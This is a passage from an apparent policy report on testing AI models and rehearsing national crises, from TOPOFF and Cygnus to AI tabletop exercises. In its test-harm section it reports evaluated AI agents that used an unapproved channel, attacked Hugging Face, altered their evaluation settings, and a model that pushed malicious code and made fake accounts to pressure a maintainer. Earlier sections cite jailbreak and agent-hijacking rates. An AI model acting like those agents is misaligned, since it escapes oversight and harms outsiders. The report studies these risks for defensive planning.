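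The same firms also assessed how well they gathered and used intelligence about attackers, and they scored above their own targets in every area. These scores measured something narrower than overall security, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who saw only the self-assessments would have formed a much more favorable impression.

The summary is good evidence that attackers can still get far by exploiting ordinary carelessness, but much weaker evidence about whether British finance is getting safer. It doesn't include the number of firms that lost control of an important service, or the number of tactics that failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The firms are also not a random sample, because the regulators choose most of them.

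### How governments test AI models

Governments usually start by testing an AI model by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the work was getting harder. They needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden answers about biology from one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

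The institute also helped sponsor a much larger public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. Attackers can easily keep trying, so blocking 97 per cent of attempts is poor protection.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. As with the British results, newer models have since replaced those tested.

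Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, described an experiment in which testers tried to hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. British and American specialists then designed new attacks for that model, and the best worked 81 per cent of the time. An official who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

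Some tests need people with secret knowledge. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing how to build one. In November 2024 the US government therefore set up an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). It brought the institute together with the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, including ten national laboratories. But outsiders can't easily check findings that depend on secret knowledge.

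NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tried to test AI in conditions closer to ordinary use. In the three levels of its pilot, testers first checked what an application could do, then attacked it, and then watched ordinary people use it. The tasks were harmless, such as planning meals or discussing a television series without revealing the plot, so NIST could try out the method without risk, but planners can learn little about a national emergency from the results.

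At an ARIA red-teaming event in October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Knight (2025) reports in Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* that the participants also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. The count of 139 does not measure how much harm any of these flaws would do.

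### From a capable model to a damaged country

Ministers cannot learn from these results how much damage the country would suffer. For example, in a realistic-looking test in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, attack an imitation company network. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the institute cautioned that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

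In the fictional hospital case, the same test result can lead to very different outcomes, depending on how many intrusions hospital staff stop. Suppose testers find that AI agents break into a copy of a hospital network in 8 attempts out of 10. If criminals attacked all sixty hospitals, they would get into about 48. Suppose staff stop half of those intrusions in time, and half of the rest do enough damage to close a hospital to ambulances. Twelve hospitals would close, and the ambulance service can cope with losing twenty. But if staff stop only one intrusion in ten, about 22 would close and the service would fail.

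A planner also needs to know what the criminals could do without the model. If they would have broken into 45 hospitals anyway, the model adds little and the money should go into ordinary security. If they would have broken into five, limiting access to the model might be the best defence. Some criminals may also be unable to get the model or have no interest in hospitals.

Ee and colleagues propose imitating a well-resourced, persistent attacker, which would help to narrow the gap. Such an attacker has money, skilled people and months to work, and uses the model as one tool among several. Testers who imitate one would therefore look for the whole route to the damage. They might find that the model gets stuck at a step a human expert could do in an hour. A test of the model alone would then understate the danger. They might also find that the model writes excellent attack code that never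 gets past the hospital's monitoring.

The banking schemes could supply most of the method. A health ministry could hire accredited testers to attack some hospitals' systems with the help of an advanced model and those of similar hospitals without it, then compare how far the attacks got and how often staff noticed them. Because patients depend on these systems, the testers would stop well before doing anything that could affect care, and doctors would help set that limit.

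This plan has serious problems. Hospitals differ, so a dozen tests might not separate the effect of the model from luck. Testers also differ in skill, and the better ones may gain less from the model. The most awkward problem is that the findings about the model would be out of date on publication. An average CBEST assessment takes 9 to 12 months, and at the pace the Paris Peace Forum cites, AI's cyber abilities would grow roughly four- to sixfold in that time. The findings about the hospitals' monitoring and staff would stay relevant for longer, and the ministry can do more about them.

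### Tests that cause harm

Testing live systems can crash them or corrupt their data. A test can also do harm when somebody mistakes it for a real event, as happened on 9 November 1979. Data from a training scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Screens there, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States.

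Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. NORAD later built a separate testing site so that staff no longer had to run test software on the missile-warning computers.

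In July 2026, two tests of AI agents affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. In the first, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cyber skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

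OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported that California sued the company that month, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

In the other test, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

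Anthropic later disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but nobody detected and reported the mistake for two months, a delay the police called unacceptable.

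Both companies changed their procedures. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their containment. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### Rules for a safe test

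The organisers of a live test first need permission from everyone whose systems it could reach. A British bank must confirm that contracts are in place before its test can proceed, and testers who lack permission for any system in scope might be committing a crime under the Computer Misuse Act. These rules work for human testers, who can read a list of forbidden systems and have good reason to obey it. The institute's replay suggests that putting such a list in an AI agent's instructions is not enough, so organisers of a test with agents also need technical barriers around every system outside the test's scope. Before they start, they should consider who would be affected if the barriers failed and have a telephone number for each.

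The subject of a test determines how much isolation is possible. Organisers who want to know what a model can do should use a closed copy of a network, with no route to the internet. Before the test, they should try to break out of it themselves and check whether the agents can reach each other or the outside world. However, a closed network is less realistic, and a model may detect that it is being tested. In the institute's investigation, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour outside a test has improved.

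A test of a working hospital cannot be isolated in this way, because the ministry wants to know about the live system. It seems sensible to have autonomous agents attack only the copy, while human testers attack the real hospital and use a model only for advice or for commands that a person approves one at a time. This slows the attack, so the test report should mention that a real AI attacker would be faster.

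The organisers of a tabletop exercise can put "exercise" at the top of every message, but labelling a secret live test this way would give it away. The control team must therefore be able to tell the test from a real attack. Under the European Commission's rules, the team hears about any detection and stops the response from escalating too far. In the hospital case, it would keep a log of every address and account the testers use. If the security staff found an intruder who wasn't in the log, the control team would know at once that the attack was real.

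The national crisis centre should have one official on duty who can reach the control team at any hour. Otherwise the hospital might report the intrusion, the cyber agency might connect it with events elsewhere, and ministers might start to respond to their own government's test as if it were a real attack. Simulated warnings should also carry a machine-readable label so that live systems reject them automatically, rather than relying on people to do so, as in 1979.

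Finally, someone must be able to stop the test without asking for permission. In both financial schemes, the firm's own control team can do this, because it knows best when a service is about to fail. For AI agents, the organisers also need an automatic stop that triggers when an agent contacts anything outside the agreed network, because agents act in seconds and a person may take minutes to notice. The organisers should practise using it before the test.

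Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done. EU testers must remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they collected. The Philadelphia case suggests that testers should also check for effects on outsiders and have a deadline for telling them. Organisers could reasonably review the logs within a day of each test with agents, and contact anyone affected on the day they find out.

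## Exercises for terrorism, cyberattack and pandemics

Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Covid-19 in 2020 each came soon after an exercise on a similar emergency, so the exercise can be compared with the real event. Both times, officials had already rehearsed many of the things that went wrong. Exercises for attacks on computers and power grids can less often be compared with a real event, but their organisers have worked out how to involve private companies, which an AI exercise would also need to do.

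### Why Congress wanted top officials to take part

In 1996 Congress ordered a five-year series of annual exercises for chemical and biological attacks. Two years later a Senate committee complained that "few of the top officials of agencies have ever fully participated" in them (Congressional Research Service, *National Level Exercises*, 2026). Congress therefore demanded an exercise with all the key people who would manage the aftermath of a real attack. Some of the hardest decisions in a large attack are about which agency should defer to another, and a deputy can only guess what the agency's head would accept.

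The result was the Top Officials series, or TOPOFF, which consisted of four full-scale exercises. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, describes all four:

| Exercise | Simulated attacks | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 (May 2000) | plague in Denver, mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | more than 6,500 people |
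| TOPOFF 2 (May 2003) | a radioactive "dirty bomb" in Seattle, plague in Chicago | 8,500 people, some of them Canadian |
| TOPOFF 3 (April 2005) | plague in New Jersey, mustard gas in Connecticut | more than 10,000 people, with linked exercises in Britain and Canada |
| TOPOFF 4 (October 2007) | dirty bombs in Portland (Oregon), Phoenix and Guam | planners from more than 40 federal bodies, and over 650 evaluators |

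Colorado's health department knew the probable weekend of the first exercise and the possible germs about eight weeks ahead, although the organisers had not announced the exercise. *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes how the department used the time to form response teams and set up a command centre. In the scenario, someone had released plague at Denver's centre for the performing arts. Hospitals had reported 783 cases by the end of the first day and 3,700 by the end of the third, with 950 deaths.

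The hospitals had no room to isolate so many patients, so the state ordered two million people to stay at home. Officials then realised that households would run out of food within days, and that essential workers would need medicine, protective equipment and permission to go out. Officials also spent much of their effort answering the hospitals' requests for help. Hoffman and Norton's most important lesson was that stopping the spread needed as much effort as treating the sick, because otherwise the demand for treatment would never fall. They expected much of this to apply to pandemic influenza too, and governments faced the same problems with Covid-19 twenty years later.

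The organisers of TOPOFF 2 told participants the scenario beforehand and prepared them with seminars. Participants valued this, but it spoiled part of the test, since many rescuers in Seattle already knew that the bomb was radioactive. In Chicago, 64 hospitals took part, and calls overwhelmed the telephone system in at least one location, which had to use three amateur radio operators. Sending a fax to every hospital could take two hours. According to the official summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), the exercise ended before the hospitals had seen half of the infected people, so it did not show how they would have coped at the peak.

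### TOPOFF 3 and Hurricane Katrina

In January 2005 the Department of Homeland Security issued a National Response Plan of more than 400 pages for all large emergencies. The TOPOFF 3 exercise was the first chance to use it. The plan created the post of principal federal official, who represented the homeland security secretary at the scene but could not give orders to other agencies. It also kept the federal coordinating officer, a presidential appointee who could direct agencies to send help.

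The players mixed up the two posts, and some went back to the older plans they knew. Federal agencies sent New Jersey a 10,000-bed mobile hospital that the state was not ready to use. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) concluded that the exercise had met its objectives, but also that people at every level of government fundamentally misunderstood the plan. Both can be true if the objective is only to try out the plan, so a minister who hears that an exercise "met its objectives" should ask what they were.

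Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, less than five months after TOPOFF 3. In *Failures in National Response Plan*, the Senate committee that investigated the response describes much the same confusion. Bruce Baughman, Alabama's emergency director, testified that "in Louisiana, we had two people in charge". This lasted until about three weeks later, when Vice Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over as principal federal official, was also made coordinating officer. Even the homeland security secretary's office seemed unsure of the plan. The secretary declared Katrina an "Incident of National Significance" on 30 August, although it had automatically become one three days earlier.

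The exercise had not helped more partly because there was too little time. FEMA ran one-day seminars on the plan in six cities in April and May, but none were in Louisiana. TOPOFF 3 was also the only large exercise of the plan before Katrina, so nobody could check in a second exercise whether the confusion had gone.

Another reason was that nobody had to fix the problem. Until 2007, the TOPOFF series had no process for turning findings into corrective actions. Each agency could correct its own faults, but the confusion over who was in charge involved several agencies, and none of them could order another to change.

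Critics also blamed the government's focus on terrorism. PBS (2006) reported that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 dealt with hurricanes. That focus cannot explain the confusion over command, which had come up in a terrorism exercise and could have affected the response to any disaster. It matters more for tasks specific to a hurricane, such as getting people without cars out of a flooded city, though officials had rehearsed that problem too.

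### Hurricane Pam

In 1998 a hurricane heading for New Orleans turned away at the last moment. State officials decided they needed a plan for a hurricane that hit the city, and in 2000 they asked FEMA for money. The money came through in March 2004, and they had to spend it by the end of September. According to *Hurricane Pam*, another chapter of the Senate committee's report, FEMA thought the state's first proposal cost too much. The state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies had covered.

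In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent a week working through a fictional storm called Pam. They had so little time that they used the exercise to write the plan, rather than to test a finished one as planners normally do. Another session planned for September did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel.

When the work resumed in July 2005, participants estimated that transport planning was less than 10 per cent complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm arrived. A New Orleans official warned that the city had reserved buses but lacked drivers qualified for an evacuation. No level of government had arranged the transport by the time Katrina hit a month later.

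Pam's designers predicted 67,000 deaths, but Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. They were much better at predicting the kinds of problems, including widespread flooding, hundreds of thousands of displaced people and overcrowded hospitals whose generators would fail. This is some reason to trust an exercise's list of problems more than its numbers.

The unfinished plan still helped. Rescuers used its method of taking people to high ground and then to medical staging areas, and FEMA's night staff searched it for tasks that nobody had started. The Senate committee thought the response would have been far better if the work on Pam had finished earlier. The case supports holding such exercises, but officials gain little from identifying a need for 600 buses if nobody has to supply them.

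### The National Level Exercise

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required FEMA to test the country's readiness for catastrophes at least every two years. The law also shifted the focus of exercises from top federal officials to everyone involved in a response, including states, cities and tribes. TOPOFF became the National Level Exercise in 2009. The name later changed again, and FEMA returned to "National Level Exercise" in 2018.

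By TOPOFF 4, the last exercise under that name, it was already hard to get cabinet secretaries interested. Ten weeks before the exercise, the homeland security secretary was still asking other departments to name a senior official to the steering committee, and some had not done so by the time it ended.

TOPOFF 4 produced 54 corrective actions. Its successor, in 2009, focused on keeping terrorists out of the country, so its planners tested only ten of those actions. In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), officials defended this by saying that changing the threat each year let them test more of the government's abilities over time. That is reasonable for a country that faces many kinds of disaster, but it leaves most of the corrective actions unchecked for years unless someone else tests them. Other agencies did run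 two exercises on dirty bombs, one of which covered long-term recovery.

Repeating an exercise can show that a problem has not been fixed. In TOPOFF 2, officials did not know what to do when the US government's colour-coded terrorism warning changed to red. TOPOFF 3 and TOPOFF 4 produced the same finding. The exercise programme's managers said this was a policy problem beyond their authority. The government abandoned the colour-coded system in 2011.

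The scenarios now alternate between hostile acts and natural disasters:

- **2018:** a major hurricane on the mid-Atlantic coast.
- **2020:** widespread cyberattacks on infrastructure. FEMA cancelled most of the exercise because its staff were dealing with Covid-19.
- **2022:** an earthquake, tsunamis and an oil spill in the Pacific Northwest.
- **2024:** a hurricane in Hawaii, made worse by cyberattacks in Guam that disrupted supplies.

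Hurricane Florence flooded much of the Carolinas in September 2018, a few months after the hurricane exercise. Because FEMA does not publish the results, outsiders cannot compare the players' mistakes with what officials later did.

The current exercise began in April 2026 and ends in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and agencies have to manage the consequences together. The participants include the state of Colorado, federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents private power companies. The Congressional Research Service lists objectives that include sharing information, managing resources and giving the public consistent messages. None of them mentions AI, but a government would need the same abilities if AI agents had done the damage. The results would be among the most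 useful in the series for planners of an AI exercise, so FEMA has a good case for releasing at least a summary.

### Cygnus and Covid-19

The UK's Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from central government, the devolved governments, the health service, prisons and eight local resilience forums. Councils and emergency services plan together in these forums. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the disease had spread across the country and a vaccine had not yet arrived. Ministers held simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

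The official report concluded that the UK's plans and resources were not enough for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One was that care homes and home carers might not be able to look after the patients hospitals planned to discharge to free beds. Another was that the government needed to have emergency laws ready.

By June 2020, the government had completed work on eight of the 22 lessons, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Officials had put some of the work aside in 2018 and 2019 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

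The completed work included an emergency bill that officials had drafted for an influenza pandemic. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. But the government had not solved the problem with social care. Between mid-March and mid-April, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a test for the virus.

Even if all 22 lessons had been completed, the country would still have had no national system for tracing contacts. The exercise started in week seven, after the period in which a government might contain a disease, so the players had no reason to ask what containment would need. The influenza assumption described earlier had much the same effect on the rest of the government's planning.

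In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held a small tabletop exercise called Exercise Alice, about an outbreak in England of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. They asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and for a better way to collect data about patients' contacts. These requests were useful, but the scenario was a limited outbreak, and nobody combined its disease with the scale of Cygnus.

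### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals, dozens of local health departments and a number of private companies. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of influenza in China and carried it home, and the first American case was in Chicago. The main exercise, held over four days in August, picked up the scenario 47 days after that case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

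The players disagreed about which federal agency was in charge and how to pay for the response. States didn't know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, ventilators or medicines because much of the production was abroad. Cities and states also differed on when to close schools.

All these problems recurred within months in the response to Covid-19. The health department led the federal response until the White House put FEMA in charge in March 2020. States bid against each other for masks. The virus had killed more than a million Americans by mid-2022, more than the exercise had forecast.

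The first Covid-19 cases appeared about four months after the August exercise, so the government had little time to act. No country can build mask factories that quickly, but the government could have agreed which agency would lead, because that needed only a decision. Fast, cheap corrections should probably have much earlier deadlines than the rest.

The failure of testing was different, because it was not among the exercise's main findings. In February 2020, many of the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave unreliable results, and for weeks the country could test very few people. The table separates problems that players had found from those that their exercises left out:

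| Problem during Covid-19 | Had players found it? | What officials had done |
|---|---|---|
| UK emergency powers | Yes, in Cygnus | Drafted a bill |
| UK social care for discharged patients | Yes, in Cygnus | Left the work unfinished |
| UK contact tracing | Only for a small outbreak, in Alice | Built no national system |
| UK lockdown | No | Made no assessment of its harms |
| US federal leadership | Yes, in Crimson Contagion | Left it unsettled |
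| US shortage of masks | Yes, in Crimson Contagion | Had little time to act |
| US test failures | No | Had no quick substitute |

These two kinds of failure need different remedies. If players have found a problem and nobody has fixed it, another exercise will probably produce the same finding, and the government would do more good by spending the money on the repair. Fixing everything the players found will not help with a problem the designers left out. For that, the designers need a different scenario, or the same one with an earlier starting point.

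### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's next large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, corrected some of the faults in Cygnus. Beforehand, 17 local resilience forums held a tabletop exercise called Solaris, and organisers used their feedback to design the main scenario. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that the forums had complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

The health department led Pegasus with the UK Health Security Agency. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local forums, and the organisers also consulted businesses, charities and academics. The players responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or a sudden paralysis of the limbs. In Parallel Parliament (2025), which reproduces parliamentary statements, the government gives three core days:

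- **18 September 2025:** emergence, when the disease first appears.
- **9 October:** containment, when officials try to stop it spreading.
- **30 October:** mitigation, when they try to limit the harm it does.

The designers thus included the stage that Cygnus skipped. The three-week gaps also gave officials time to prepare for the next phase, as they might in a real pandemic. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

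Pegasus also let officials try a new tool, which the Cabinet Office had built to estimate how many people a given emergency would hit especially hard. Covid-19 had shown the need for such a tool, and a pandemic exercise was a good way to test whether officials could use its estimates while making decisions.

Early findings from Pegasus informed the pandemic strategy that the government published in March 2026, before the exercise's final report. The strategy replaced an influenza strategy from 2011. HEFMA, a trade body for health service managers, reports in *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports it. The strategy sets out how the UK should improve its abilities by 2030, but the government stresses that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not specify who would do what. Officials have yet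 to show that they can turn the findings into working instructions, the step at which the American response plan failed in 2005.

The full report is due in winter 2026, so it is too early to count how many of the lessons the government has acted on. Ministers have said that lessons from the disease in the exercise will apply to diseases that spread differently. British planners once made a similar claim about influenza. The claim is safer this time because the players practised containment, but the next exercise should use a disease with a different route of transmission.

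### Cyber Storm, GridEx and Locked Shields

Companies own most of the computers and power lines that a cyberattack would damage, so an exercise for officials alone leaves out many of the people who would have to respond. TOPOFF 3 was the first exercise in its series to include the private sector, and 156 private organisations took part. Companies could not tell which of two federal centres to call, and some feared that officials or competitors would misuse commercial secrets. Joining one network for sharing warnings required an FBI records check, and full membership of another, for financial firms, cost up to $50,000 a year. FEMA then failed to budget for recruiting companies to TOPOFF 4, and those that took part said the planners should have involved them earlier.

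Exercises designed around companies have had more success. CISA has sponsored Cyber Storm roughly every two years since 2006. Cyber Storm IX, in April 2024, had more than 2,200 participants, including hundreds of public and private organisations and some foreign partners. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*, they responded to a simulated coordinated attack on cloud computing, where the provider and the customer share responsibility for security. Companies can use the exercise to test their own response plans, so they have a reason to join besides public spirit.

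In April 2024, criminals began using stolen passwords to enter the accounts of companies that kept data with Snowflake, a cloud firm. Investigators notified about 165 customers that they might be affected. The criminals got in through customer accounts that did not require a second proof of identity, not by breaking into Snowflake's own systems. Snowflake had let customers decide whether to require that proof. Cyber Storm's players had just rehearsed this kind of divided responsibility, but the exercise came too late to prevent the thefts.

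In GridEx, the North American electricity industry practises responding to combined cyber and physical attacks on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the industry's reliability standards, has run the exercise every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Participation grew from about 75 organisations in 2011 to about 250 in 2023. Power companies play from their own control rooms for two days and adapt the scripted events to their own equipment, while senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise.

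NERC can penalise companies that break its standards, which might make them reluctant to reveal weaknesses in front of it. It therefore has its information-sharing centre run GridEx, and keeps the centre separate from the staff who enforce the standards. Companies also have practical reasons to take part, since they can use GridEx for the regular tests they must run of their plans for cyber incidents, and control-room staff can earn training credits.

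After the 2015 exercise, the industry set up a scheme for power companies to lend each other cyber specialists in an emergency. A month after the exercise, hackers in Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and engineers restored it by operating switches by hand. No cyberattack has yet caused a similar outage in North America, so there is still no direct evidence of how well the scheme would work against a large attack.

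A Nato-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia has run the Locked Shields competition since 2010, normally once a year, though it cancelled the 2020 edition because of Covid-19. Teams defend copies of the same fictional country's networks against live attacks by the organisers' red team. They also have to write reports, answer legal questions and respond to the press. The organisers score and rank the teams. The 2025 edition had 17 teams, mostly formed by two or more countries, and about 4,000 participants from 41 nations.

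In a national exercise, one government faces one scenario once. If it does badly, the evaluators cannot easily tell whether the plan was poor or the scenario unusually hard. Locked Shields makes this easier to judge because 17 teams face the same attack. If 15 of them miss the same intrusion, the technique is probably hard to detect, and if only two miss it, those two teams need to improve their detection.

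Competition also distorts behaviour. Countries send their best specialists, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the staff on duty on an ordinary night would perform. Teams that return each year learn what the judges reward, and may get better at the contest faster than at defending real networks. The ranking would be more informative if someone compared it with how the same countries later handled real attacks.

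GridEx and Cyber Storm are repeated exercises that don't rank participants, which encourages more openness because nobody loses by admitting a mistake. But companies choose much of their own scenario, so evaluators can't compare one company with another. Organisers could make some comparison possible by including one identical problem in every scenario and letting each participant design the rest.

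The US National Guard's Cyber Shield is another annual exercise. *Cyber Shield 2026 Validates Guard Cyber Readiness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Ramirez-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people from the military, government, industry and 23 partner nations practised defending infrastructure in July 2026. A drawback of such exercises is that national agencies run many of them separately, and in the US nobody has to coordinate them with the National Level Exercise or combine their findings.

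### Applying these methods to AI

The closest parallel between these exercises and AI risk planning is private ownership. Companies usually own advanced AI models, as they do power grids, so the methods used in GridEx should also work for AI. An AI developer would be more willing to reveal a weakness if the exercise staff were separate from its regulator, and more willing to attend if the exercise counted towards a test it already had to run.

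Mutual aid would be harder for AI developers than for neighbouring power companies, which use similar equipment and seldom compete for the same customers. AI developers are rivals, and an engineer sent to help another company contain its model might see that company's most valuable secrets. An exercise could test whether mutual aid is workable by giving two developers an hour to agree on what the visiting engineer may look at.

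Past exercises have also covered emergencies that cross borders. In TOPOFF 3, Britain and Canada ran their own exercises at the same time as the American one, with linked simulated attacks affecting all three countries. Several governments could rehearse an AI emergency in the same way, using one shared set of facts. They would need a faster timeline than the one in Pegasus, because a virus takes weeks to travel from an island, while criminals could use the same open-weight model in ten countries on the same morning.

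Disputed attribution takes more preparation to simulate, and TOPOFF 3 again offers a method. Its designers invented a terrorist network and wrote files on its members, with photographs and driving licence numbers. Analysts started to receive clues 30 days before the exercise. Designers of an AI exercise could write fictional logs for a developer and a cloud provider, with a false trail leading to the wrong country. Ministers would then have to choose a response before the analysts agreed on who was responsible, or on whether anyone had ordered the attack.

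A more serious difference is that AI planners lack comparable events. Pam's designers had dozens of earlier studies, scientific models of flooding and a recent near miss, and they still overestimated deaths by a factor of more than thirty. AI planners have a few incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but none that caused a national emergency. They can borrow organisational problems for their exercises from other fields, since confusion over who is in charge occurred in terrorism, hurricane and pandemic cases. They have much less to base the technical problems on, and should expect to leave out something important, as the designers of Cygnus did.

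An AI adversary also changes much faster than the older threats. Three of the four TOPOFF exercises used pneumonic plague, and the disease behaved the same way in 2005 as in 2000, so what Denver's doctors learned was still useful in New Jersey. At the doubling time the Paris Peace Forum cites, AI's cyber abilities would grow more than thirtyfold in the two years between National Level Exercises. If a government did worse in the second exercise, evaluators could not tell whether it had failed to fix the problems found in the first or had faced a stronger attacker.

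Organisers can partly solve this by repeating one task unchanged in every exercise. In the hospital example, they could give the government the same starting information each time and measure how long it takes to issue a lawful order to the cloud provider, while the red cell uses the newest abilities in the rest of the exercise. They could compare these times to see whether the government had improved, and use the number of hospitals lost to judge whether it had improved fast enough.

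## AI crisis exercises held so far

Nearly all AI exercises on the public record are tabletops, and the exceptions are a few wargames about the race to build advanced AI. RAND, the American research organisation, has published the most results of any organiser and has held exercises on both sides of the Atlantic.

### RAND's "Day After" method

RAND first used its "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation. It then adapted the format to attacks on computer networks, with players from the national security community and the telecommunications industry, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains.

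In the AI version, called Infinite Potential, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drafted and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. Some groups finish by "backcasting", asking what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

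Notetakers record the questions that the players' decisions depended on, and the capabilities and plans the players wished they had. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

Players need no preparation, so RAND can run the exercise often. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. However, the organisers write the second turn in advance, so a group gets the same one whether its first decision was excellent or terrible. The exercise can therefore show how players reason and what they feel they lack, but not whether their decisions would have worked.

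### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts, so most players in the first three runs were analysts playing officials.

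In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups spent much of this turn on who was responsible, because their response depended on it. If it was China, players saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or pre-empt an attack on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system acting alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

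Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They called these "no-regret" options, but the label does not fit isolating data centres, because in the fictional hospital case suspending even a few cloud accounts would have disrupted cancer treatment.

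Players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but didn't know which ones they were or whether the government could do it. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too general for deciding what to shut down. Foreign companies may have made many of the machines, so officials would also need their cooperation. Some players proposed building a physical off switch into each machine. Groups that discussed this in the backcast worried about civil rights and about security, since an attacker might use the switch.

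In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

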